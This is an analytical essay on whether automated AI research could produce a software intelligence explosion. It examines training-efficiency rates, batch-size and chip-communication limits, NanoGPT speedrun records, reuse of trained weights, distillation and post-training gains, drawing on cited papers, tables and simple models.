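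Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which labs keep training larger transformers with the same twofold improvement to the design. The transformers' efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. A lab that wants shorter runs needs to beat its own previous method, so it can use the twofold gain to halve a run once, and then it needs a new idea.

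If only the scale-independent gains continued, training efficiency would double about every eight years. Tenfold faster research would then shorten the doubling time to about ten months, rather than the month or two that Eth and Davidson guessed. This case is pessimistic because it leaves out better data and any new scale-dependent discoveries. It also requires extrapolating very far from the evidence, since the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters (weights) and frontier models have hundreds of billions or more.

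Better data may explain much of the rest. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that tenfold yearly progress would make training a million times as efficient over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs. Ho thinks cleaner, more targeted and often synthetic training data accounts for a large part of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues credit better data with at most a threefold gain, but they base that estimate on comparisons of web datasets and call it highly uncertain.

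Reaching a fixed capability with less training computation isn't always enough for an SIE, which needs successors that are both quicker to train and better at research. Distillation, one way of using data, illustrates this. A new model learns from the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Distillation greatly reduces the computation needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't by itself give a lab a model better than the teacher.

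The computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold in seven years. Ho compares GPT-3 with a much newer model that used the same amount of training computation and did substantially better on a test of general knowledge, and estimates from this that efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year. Ho's best guess, allowing for all kinds of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. That range corresponds to doubling times of two months to a year.

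These findings have opposite implications for how likely an SIE is. Faster software progress implies higher returns to research, but if some of it came from larger training runs, existing estimates overstate how much researchers contributed. On balance, Ho came to think an SIE was less likely, though still possible. Scale-dependent methods are also harder to find because a small experiment may not reveal their value, so a lab looking for them has to use part of its fixed stock of chips for large tests.

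### How much depends on the rate

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates how much the rate of efficiency progress affects whether an SIE happens at all. The model treats AI research as a large set of tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research output a unit of computation produces on those tasks. An SIE requires both to improve fast enough. If capability improves too slowly, the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress, and if efficiency does, a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

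Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and an SIE occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an SIE. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an SIE occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. An SIE never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

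The rate is so uncertain because the four estimates behind it disagree.

| What the estimate measures | Doubling time of efficiency | Weight in Tadepalli's average |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed to run a model at a fixed score, inferred from prices | 7 months | 1/2 |
| Pretraining computation for fixed performance | 8.4 months | 1/6 |
| Training computation for fixed performance in image recognition | 9 months | 1/6 |
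| Scale-independent gains in language-model training | about 8 years | 1/6 |

With the weighted average, each doubling of cumulative research input yields 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the threshold of 1 for a software intelligence explosion. With the last row alone, each doubling of input would yield only about 0.1 doublings of efficiency, and there would be no explosion.

In this model, "compute" means the inference compute used to run AI researchers. The model contains no training runs, so the 45% doesn't measure uncertainty about how far those runs can shrink. But three of the four estimates come from training, so the disagreement among them matters here too. If training efficiency also had returns of 1.07, a lab in the earlier toy example could make each run only about 4% shorter than the last without losing the acceleration in research.

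Cheaper inference can even require longer training. A lab can train a small model on far more text than usual so that it performs like a larger one but costs less to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the cost of inference tenfold this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training computation. Some of the recent fall in the price of running AI may therefore have required longer training runs.

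### Two ways to halve the computation

Even if a better method halves the computation, it might not halve the time. Training proceeds in steps. In each one, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to adjust the model's weights to improve its predictions, and make the adjustment. The next step starts from the new weights, so a lab can't run the steps side by side. For a standard language model,

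$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{training tokens}}{\text{tokens per batch}} \qquad\quad \text{computation} \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{training tokens}$$

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the time each step takes.

Suppose a 100-day run trains a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens, in batches of 20 million tokens. A better data filter might let the lab reach the same capability with half the tokens, and a better network design might let it do so with half the weights. Either change would halve the computation, but only the data filter would also halve the number of training steps.

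| | Original run | Half the tokens | Half the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 million | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Computation (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Days, if arithmetic sets the time per step | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Days, if the time per step can't fall | 100 | 50 | 100 |

When chips spend nearly all their time on arithmetic, a model with half the weights takes half as long per step. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports that doubling the size of the model roughly doubled the time per step in its training runs. The paper also considers the opposite extreme, in which chips do all the arithmetic for a token at once. Training time then depends only on the number of steps, so a smaller model saves no time.

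Real runs are a long way from that extreme. Each step has a minimum duration because the calculation has to pass through the model's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and the chips have to exchange results along the way. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) put the minimum delay at about 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication, with four multiplications per layer. For a model with 100 layers, that makes 3.6 milliseconds per step, so a million steps would take at least an hour even with unlimited chips. Each step in the example takes 8.6 seconds, about 2,400 times as long as the minimum, so the smaller model would also finish in close to 50 days.

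### How large a batch can get

A lab can also reduce the number of steps by using larger batches. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best adjustment to the weights. While batches are small, doubling them gives a better estimate and roughly halves the number of steps. Beyond the *critical batch size*, most of the extra text in a batch only repeats what the rest already shows. If $B$ is the batch size and $B_{\text{crit}}$ the critical size, the formula that Bergsma and colleagues use gives

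$$\frac{\text{tokens needed}}{\text{fewest possible}} = 1 + \frac{B}{B_{\text{crit}}} \qquad\quad \frac{\text{steps needed}}{\text{fewest possible}} = 1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}$$

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. With batches ten times larger, the steps fall to 1.1 times the minimum, but the tokens rise to 11 times the minimum. On a fixed stock of chips that are already busy, processing the extra tokens would make the run much longer.

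The limit matters because a lab trying to shorten its runs has to divide each step among the same number of chips. As the model gets smaller, each step involves less work, and eventually the chips spend more time waiting for data than calculating. A larger batch would give them more to do, but a batch above the critical size would waste much of the work.

Recent measurements suggest that batches can be made somewhat larger. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size at different points during the training of two open language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. In both, it started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. By starting with small batches and doubling them twice, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps. The run would take 43% less time only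 with enough extra chips to process the larger batches as quickly as the small ones. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports almost no loss of quality when batches grew from 256,000 to 2 million tokens for a model trained on 10.4 billion tokens. That increase cuts the number of steps to about an eighth.

Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens, regardless of model size. This could make shorter runs harder to speed up. If a lab training at the critical batch size halves its tokens, the critical batch size falls by 29%. If the lab shrinks its batches to match, the number of steps also falls by only 29%.

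However, the square-root rule comes from varying the amount of text under the same basic training method, so it may not apply when a better method reaches the same capability with less text. In an older theory, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, the critical size depends on how well the model predicts text. An equally good model would then have the same critical size, and halving the tokens would halve the steps. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) offers some support for this view. It compares a newer optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), Muon, with the standard one, Adam. Muon needed fewer tokens, and its advantage didn't shrink as batches grew, so at the same batch size it also needed proportionally fewer steps.

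### When the chips start waiting

Moving data between chips reduces efficiency well before training reaches the minimum delay per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that a three-month run starts using its chips less efficiently above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Specialised high-bandwidth connections could raise that threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Above 10³¹ FLOP, no number of chips could finish the run in three months, because the unavoidable delays alone would take longer than that.

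These limits fall with the square of the time available. A model with twice as many weights also needs about twice as many tokens, so training it takes four times the computation and, with the same batch size, twice as many steps. Halving the time therefore halves the largest model a lab can train and cuts the computation used to train it to a quarter. But a fixed stock of chips can still do half the computation in half the time, so a lab gets closer to the limits as it shortens its runs.

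The next table shows how short a three-month run could become, with the same chips, before it reached each limit.

| Computation in the three-month run | Slows on ordinary connections | Slows on specialised connections | Cannot be shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 9 days | 2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 3 months | 22 hours | 2 hours |
| 10²⁹ FLOP | already slower | 9 days | 22 hours |

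If the growth rate that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed in 2024 has continued, the largest runs in late 2026 use around 10²⁷ FLOP. Davidson's spreadsheet starts at 10²⁹. The limits could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. They assume batches of 4 million tokens and rise with the square of the batch size, so batches of 17 million would raise them about 18-fold. Even so, the estimates suggest that the physical minimum for a frontier run is hours or days, not months. Ord showed that any minimum rules out a finite-time singularity, but one this short would still allow a very fast explosion.

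A data centre's total capacity can give the wrong impression of how quickly it could finish one run. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month, or one every 1.3 days if they ran one after another. GPT-4's training used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the square rule, a 1.3-day run on ordinary connections would start to slow down at about a tenth of that. With specialised connections, the limit is about ten times GPT-4's total, so the runs could follow each other at full speed. With ordinary connections, the site would do better to run several at once, which would produce more models without shortening the wait for the first.

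### If only part of a doubling saves time

The $N+1$ rule charges one software doubling for halving a training run. To see what happens when a doubling saves less time, let $f$ be the fraction of each efficiency doubling that becomes saved time, measured on a logarithmic scale. One doubling then multiplies the length of a run by $2^{-f}$, and halving it takes $1/f$ doublings. The rule becomes

$$N \;\to\; N + \frac{1}{f}$$

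The earlier correction, which accounts for the research ability a lab gives up when it shortens a run, changes similarly, from $N(1+p)$ to $N(1+p/f)$. The table uses $N = 5$ and $p = 0.3$. Its last two columns compare the length of the whole explosion with that of one that needs no retraining.

| $f$ | Run length after one efficiency doubling | Explosion under $N + 1/f$ | Explosion under $N(1+p/f)$ |
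|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 19% longer | 28% longer |
| 0.5 | 71% | 37% longer | 56% longer |
| 0.25 | 84% | 75% longer | 2.1 times as long |
| 0.1 | 93% | 2.9 times as long | 3.8 times as long |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured $f$ for frontier training, and it would probably change as runs got shorter. As long as arithmetic takes up most of each step, halving the computation nearly halves the time, so $f$ is near 1. But $f$ can be lower if the efficiency estimate comes from years when computation was growing, because an apparent doubling may turn out to be a smaller gain on a fixed stock of chips and so save less time.

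Once the number of steps determines the length of a run, $f$ depends on how the lab saves computation. If it trains on fewer tokens with the same batch size, $f$ is still 1. If it cuts weights and tokens by the same proportion, halving the computation takes a 29% cut to each. That leaves 71% of the steps, so $f$ is 0.5. If the critical batch size also falls with the square root of the number of tokens, $f$ drops to 0.25. If the lab saves only on weights, $f$ is 0, unless the smaller model also has fewer layers. With an $f$ of 0, training time has reached a floor, and no number of efficiency doublings would halve it.

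### Timed runs on the same chips

The clearest evidence that software can shorten training comes from an open competition, the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model, originally a copy of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed level of accuracy on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The chips and the target stay the same, so each new record comes from better software.

| Date | Training time |
|---|---|
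| Early 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| February 2026 | 95.2 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |

The first three times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Training became 35 times as fast in a little over two years, but progress was very uneven. Training was 15 times as fast by January 2025, then sped up by only another factor of 2.3 over the next 17 months.

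The May 2026 record works as the shortening argument describes. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes a small change to the network that made the model learn better, so the team could stop training 30 steps earlier. The February record came from faster code rather than better learning. *Aster* (2026) describes an AI system that saved 1.6 seconds by rewriting low-level code to move data more efficiently and avoid repeating calculations. Changes like this save time even if the number of steps stays the same, but their gains are limited because a lab can't use more than 100% of its chips' arithmetic capacity.

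AI systems went from copying records to setting them in about a year. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) asked AI agents to reproduce 19 existing human records, sometimes with hints as detailed as a short paper. By April 2026, METR (2026) had counted four recent records credited to AI agents. An AI system also set the latest time in the table, and Wang (2026) credits it with cutting the record from 79.7 seconds.

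Each of these AI gains is small. Aster's record was 1.6% faster than the previous one, and the June record was 3% faster than the one before it. If each improvement shortens a run by 2%, it takes 34 improvements to halve it. The best-known gain on a frontier model was also small. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its AI coding agent, had made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, because that piece took up about a twentieth of it.

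Small improvements can also take a lot of computation to find. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps, mainly by changing the optimizer and its settings. The better agent cut the number from 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% reduction. Together the agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 chip-hours. A lab can make that many attempts on a tiny model but not on a frontier one, so it has to hope that improvements found in small runs also work in large ones.

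Some speedrun improvements do carry over to larger models. Muon first drew attention in the speedrun, and *Aster* notes that it later helped to train Kimi K2, a large Chinese model. Speedrun improvements have also made it quicker to match the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 168 hours on 32 chips in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), slightly beat its score in 3.04 hours on eight newer chips, for \$73 instead of about \$43,000. That 600-fold fall in cost comes partly from cheaper and faster hardware, which an SIE would not have. A later version took 2.76 hours, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify, mainly because doubling the batch size to a million tokens made training about 5% faster. The old batch size had come from tests on a smaller model, and the larger model could use bigger batches.

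## Carrying trained weights over to the next model

Every speedrun attempt starts from random weights, but a frontier lab already has a trained model. If the lab could carry some of what that model has learned over to its successor, it might have a better AI researcher long before a full training run would end. The lab could keep training the old network on better data, enlarge or alter the network and then train it further, or use its outputs to train a new one.

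Labs already reuse trained weights for some models and train others from scratch. OpenAI went more than a year between fully retrained base models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, and released several other models in between.

### Training the old network on better data

Continued pretraining trains a finished base model on more text, adjusting the weights of the same network. The most delicate setting is the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Labs lower it towards the end of a run so that the weights settle, then have to raise it again for the model to learn much from new text. If they raise it too far, the new training overwrites what the model learned earlier.

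In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested whether such updates can replace retraining. They sorted web pages into 114 monthly batches, from May 2013 to July 2024, and trained models with 3 billion weights on one month at a time. Training used 110 billion tokens for the first month and 330 billion in total for the other 113. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, at points about two years apart in the data, on a total of 1.16 trillion tokens. With the best settings, the updated model predicted unseen web pages about as well as the models trained from scratch, using 2.6 times less computation.

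After the first model, each model trained from scratch took an average of 175 billion tokens, while the updates over the same interval took 55 billion. On the same chips, updating would take about a third as long as retraining. It would also produce an improved model every month, after 3 billion tokens, rather than only at the end of a full training run.

Half the text in each of these updates came from earlier months. Without this replay, the models became much worse at predicting older pages. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion weights similarly lost general ability gradually as it trained on specialised text. Mixing in a little of the original data reduced this forgetting. But replay can hurt performance in fields that change quickly. In *TiC-LM*, it improved results on the documentation for NumPy, a software library from 1995, but worsened them on the documentation for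 PyTorch, a 2016 library for building neural networks. AI research during an SIE would presumably be closer to the PyTorch case.

The updated models also scored slightly lower on 22 standard tests, between 48.8 and 50.1 compared with 50.6 for the last fresh model, even though they had trained on twice as many tokens. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have kept a bias towards the 2013 pages it learned from first. When they trained the 2013 model on all the later months at once, it reached only 49.9.

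That experiment used newer data rather than better data, so it is only a rough guide to an SIE. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, provides a closer example. It started with Kimi K2.5, another developer's model with about a trillion weights, and continued its pretraining on mostly code before applying reinforcement learning. Cursor also tested this recipe on a smaller model, using three amounts of continued pretraining (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). The better the model predicted code after pretraining, the more reward it earned after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Better data can therefore improve an existing network and make its later post-training more productive.

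### Enlarging or altering the network

A lab can also add layers to a trained network, widen existing layers or replace a component. The new weights are untrained and can disturb what the old ones do. A common solution is to set some of the new weights to zero, so that the larger network initially gives the same outputs as the smaller one.

Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) found in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* that a less careful method works better. They multiplied the old weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros and added random noise to all the weights. In language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion weights, doubling the size gave the most reliable speed-up over training from scratch. Beyond some larger growth factor, training from scratch did just as well. They argue that as the growth factor rises, the old network makes up less of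 the new one, and eventually does more to keep it near a poor solution than to speed up its training.

The advantage also faded with longer training and was clearest at 20 tokens per weight or fewer. It is hard to say whether frontier models fall within that range. According to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, uses about 37 billion of them for any one token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 22 tokens per weight if all the weights are counted, and 400 if only those used for each token are counted. Mallik and colleagues tested only networks that use all their weights for every token, so their results don't show which count matters.

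Developers have used growth in larger models. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) cites Qwen1.5-MoE, whose developers split parts of a model with 1.8 billion weights into many "experts", only some of which are used for each token. The resulting model matched a 7-billion-weight model for about a quarter of the training cost, although some of that saving probably came from the expert design. The developers of LongCat-Flash trained a 14-layer network and stacked two copies to make a 28-layer one. But the small network had trained on only tens of billions of tokens, and the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) warns that training it for too long might have made the large one learn less efficiently. Stacking a briefly trained network is a good way to begin a new run, but this example doesn't show that a finished frontier model would be a good starting point.

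A lab with a fixed stock of chips also can't keep growing its models during an SIE, because doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the computation for each token, both in training and in use.

Replacing a component avoids that problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of a text. The old version compared each token with every earlier one, while the new version selects the 2,048 most relevant. Engineers first trained only the new selector to imitate the old attention, using 2.1 billion tokens, and then trained the whole network on another 944 billion (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

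The altered model performed about as well as before and cost much less to run on long texts. The change took about 6% as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. In a three-month run, 6% of the tokens would take about six days, though DeepSeek's passages were 128,000 tokens long, so each token took more compute. In an SIE, an alteration like this would let the same chips run more AI researchers but wouldn't make them smarter.

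### Teaching a successor with the old model's outputs

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on real text and on the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, assigns to every possible next word. No weights carry over, so the student can have a completely different design, but it still needs its own training run.

To be useful in an SIE, a teacher has to help a student that will surpass it. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) tested this with 24 teachers of different sizes and amounts of training. Each taught a 1.7-billion-weight student, which trained on 50 billion tokens.

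Even a teacher with less than half as many weights as the student and 60% as much training raised the student's average test accuracy by 1.3%. A teacher that differed from the student only in its random starting point raised accuracy by 1.5%, and the best teacher raised it by 4.3%. With weak teachers, the student had to learn mostly from the real text, and the weakest teachers made the student worse whatever mix of real text and teacher output Lu and Liu used. They note that for a frontier model, the best available teacher is often the previous generation.

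These gains may not justify the extra computation. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so a teacher as large as its student adds about a third to the computation for the run. In Lu and Liu's experiments, increasing ordinary training from 50 to 80 billion tokens cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by about 5%. A third more training would probably cut it by about 3%, while the identical teacher cut it by only 1%. With a fixed stock of chips, the lab would have done better to train for longer.

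Developers more often have the teacher write training text for the student. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, all from the same base model, and used their answers to train the final version of DeepSeek-V3.2. It nearly matched each specialist in its field, and further reinforcement learning closed the remaining gap. Labs can therefore use distillation to combine improvements from several models without pretraining a new one.

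### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The best-documented test of repeatedly altering a trained network is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the team video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes more than twenty "surgeries" on the network over ten months of training. Some gave it new information or new actions, others adapted it to new versions of the game, and one doubled the size of its main layer.

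The team could usually set new weights so that the system played exactly as before. This was impossible for the main layer, which feeds its output back into itself, so they used very small random weights there. They could rarely remove anything, so inputs that had become useless stayed in the network, fixed at constant values.

After OpenAI Five had beaten the world champions, the team trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final design.

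| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Training computation (petaflop/s-days) | 770 | 150 |
| Major alterations | over 20 | none |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

(A petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figures cover only the chips that adjusted the weights, about 30% of the total cost.)

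Surgery saved a lot of time while the design was still changing. Berner and colleagues give a "naive" estimate that training from scratch for two months after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months. Surgery also meant that the team always had a skilled model on which to test the next change, and it let them move that model to a new version of the game eight days before the championship match.

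But the altered system levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun reached with a fifth of the computation. Inherited weights may explain only part of this, since Rerun used the final settings from the start and used no computation on experiments. Rerun also depended on ten months of lessons from OpenAI Five, so the team couldn't have trained it first. This suggests that a lab in an SIE should alter its current model while research continues, then train a new one from scratch once enough improvements have built up. The exact ratios may not carry over to language models, which are thousands of times larger and learn mainly from text.

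### Which improvements need a fresh start

The next table sorts software improvements by how they could reach a network that has already trained.

| Improvement | How to apply it to a trained network | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Switch to it during a run | Only speeds up the rest of the run |
| Better data | Continue pretraining | Needs replay to limit forgetting; early data may leave a bias |
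| Better optimizer or settings | Switch during a run | Earlier training doesn't benefit |
| Replacement component | Train the new part, then the whole network | Works only if the new part can take over the old one's role |
| More layers or wider layers | Enlarge the network and keep training | Most reliable up to about double the size |
| New tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens) | Often a fresh start | The first and last layers depend on the old tokens |
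| New overall architecture | A fresh start, possibly with the old model as teacher | Old weights have no counterpart in the new design |

The line between changes that let a lab reuse trained weights and changes that require training from scratch is not fixed. Changing the attention mechanism might once have seemed to require a fresh start, and a lab that changes its tokenizer could try to keep most of the network and retrain the layers that depend on the tokenizer. Li and colleagues used one tokenizer throughout their eleven years of data and left open whether changing it along the way would help.

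Nobody has measured what share of future progress would fall into each row, and the evidence from past progress is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the largest gain came from switching to transformers, which no lab could have done by adjusting its old networks. Anson Ho attributes much of the more recent progress to better data, which a lab can add at any time. If AI researchers mostly find better data, much of their work could reach the current model within days or weeks, but new architectures would still require a full training run.

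### How quickly old training loses its value

Even a perfect transfer of weights saves less training time as software improves. If training is now $e$ times as efficient as it was during the old run, a lab can repeat that run in $1/e$ of the original time, so inheriting the old weights can save at most that much.

Suppose the lab now trains for as long as the original run lasted. A fresh model gets $e$ times the original effective compute. A model that keeps the old weights gets $e+1$ times as much, less whatever fraction $\delta$ it loses to forgetting, old biases or an outdated design. Reuse gives the better model only if

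$$(1-\delta)(e+1) > e, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta < \frac{1}{e+1}$$

The table applies this to an original run of 90 days.

| Efficiency gain since the old run | Most time that reuse can save | Loss at which a fresh run becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 45 days | 33% |
| 4-fold | 22 days | 20% |
| 8-fold | 11 days | 11% |
| 30-fold | 3 days | 3% |

OpenAI's two fully retrained models were more than a year apart, and at Epoch AI's estimated pace, efficiency at least tripled in that time. An old run of the same length would save at most a third of a new one, and a loss of over 25% would cancel the benefit. If efficiency doubled every month, the old run would save only a quarter of a new one after two months. This is also why the original run shrinks to a small part of accumulated training in Davidson's spreadsheet for Forethought.

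Continued training saves computation and also avoids the wait for a new model to catch up with the old one. That wait helped lengthen the explosion from 15 months to 23 in the earlier calculation with $N = 3$. A lab that combined continued training with occasional fresh runs would probably fall between the two approaches, but both kinds of training would compete for the same chips.

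## Gains from post-training and inference on a fixed base model

A lab can also improve post-training and inference without retraining its base model. If this makes the AI systems doing its research better every week, research can keep speeding up while the next base model trains, and the length of the training run matters less. Davidson, writing for Forethought, allows an exception to his ten-month limit if these gains are large, because they "could potentially allow very fast takeoff".

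Eth and Davidson are equally tentative in suggesting that scaffolding, prompting and short fine-tuning phases might sustain progress, and that labs might find new ways to modify parts of an existing system. Part of their argument is that if training time became the main constraint on progress, labs would have good reason to work on methods that don't need it. Such methods also take much less computing power to test than pretraining methods, which helps when the stock of chips is fixed.

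### How an existing model gets better at research

Reinforcement learning improves a fixed base model by giving it practice on many problems, which makes it better at planning, checking its work and recovering from mistakes. This requires its own training run, but post-training takes "much less time" than a full frontier run, according to Forethought's comparison of intelligence explosions. Labs have been shifting effort toward post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

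Scaffolds and tools expand what a model can do. A model that can only write text can propose an experiment, while one with a code editor and a cluster of chips can also run it, read the results and try again. Engineers can give a new tool to every copy of a model within hours or days, unless the model needs fine-tuning to use it well.

Once a model can use longer reasoning, the lab can increase it without further preparation by changing a setting. Each copy then works through more steps before it answers, which takes extra computation for every answer.

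More efficient serving lets the same chips run more copies, or run each copy faster. Besides quantization, engineers can remove weights that contribute little, reuse intermediate results and send easy tasks to smaller models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that such improvements can lower running costs immediately.

In Davidson and Houlden's growth model for Forethought, doubling the number of AI copies makes research 23% faster, but doubling the speed at which each copy thinks makes it 41% faster. Speed helps more because additional copies duplicate some of each other's work.

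The compute needed to run a model could matter most at the very beginning of an SIE. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that the first AI able to automate research has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand experts. The lab could multiply the amount of research its AIs do, without changing the base model, just by reducing the compute this thinking takes.

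### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare a new prompt with a new pretraining method, researchers need a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have brought the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute $C$, and measure its performance $P$ on some test.
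2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance $P^*$.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach $P^*$.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

Suppose a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP answers 40% of a test correctly, and 55% with a web browser. If models without a browser need $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to reach 55%, the browser has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

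Davidson and colleagues estimated gains from published results rather than running experiments, and often they could establish only a lower limit. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20 times.

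Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute. The table lists a selection of the techniques, and its third column expresses the one-time compute as time on the chips from a 100-day training run, assuming fine-tuning uses them as efficiently.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training | Cost of each answer |
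|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on tests of facts, maths and dates | 2.4 hours | unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, acts and learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a coding test | none | about 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | 1.2 hours | 200 times |
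| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text | about 5 in science, over 67 in maths | 10 days | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 7.4 hours | unchanged |

These times are far shorter than a pretraining run, which is the main argument for a fast loop. But most of these techniques help with particular kinds of task, as the last row shows, while more pretraining tends to help with almost everything. Gains of 20 or 3,900 times therefore don't mean that the models had become that much better trained in general. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together. Researchers had successfully combined some techniques, but Davidson and colleagues didn't know how much all of them would bring in total, or whether the gains would persist in models trained with more compute.

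### What reasoning models added

The survey came out before reasoning models, the most important post-training advance so far. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, applies the four-step calculation to o1 and GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1. A comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic gave gains between 1 and 100 times, with a central figure of about 10.

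A tenfold gain is a little over three doublings. If training efficiency doubles every seven and a half months, pretraining research takes about two years to produce as much. Yet Epoch AI thinks that the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they were based on, which would be at most 20 days on the chips from a 100-day run. (The real time could be longer, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write out its attempts one token at a time.)

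This is the best available evidence that a lab can get a lot more out of a base model without retraining it, but it isn't clean. Outsiders can't be sure which models share a base, and the estimate ignores other improvements made around the same time. The gain was uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, and creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken were among those that improved least. Mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, gained most. AI research involves plenty of both, but it also involves judging which idea deserves a large experiment, which can't be checked quickly.

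Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its combined index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Labs were buying more chips and pretraining new models throughout, so we can't tell from the index how much of the acceleration would have happened on a fixed base model.

The gain came partly from better training and partly from longer thinking. The split matters because training happens once, whereas longer thinking uses chips for as long as the model works. Using the Claude models, Epoch AI attributes roughly half of the gain to each. Ord gives longer thinking a larger role, attributing most of the initial improvement to it (*How well does RL scale*, the web version of the essay). Ord also estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more thinking takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning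 (*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*).

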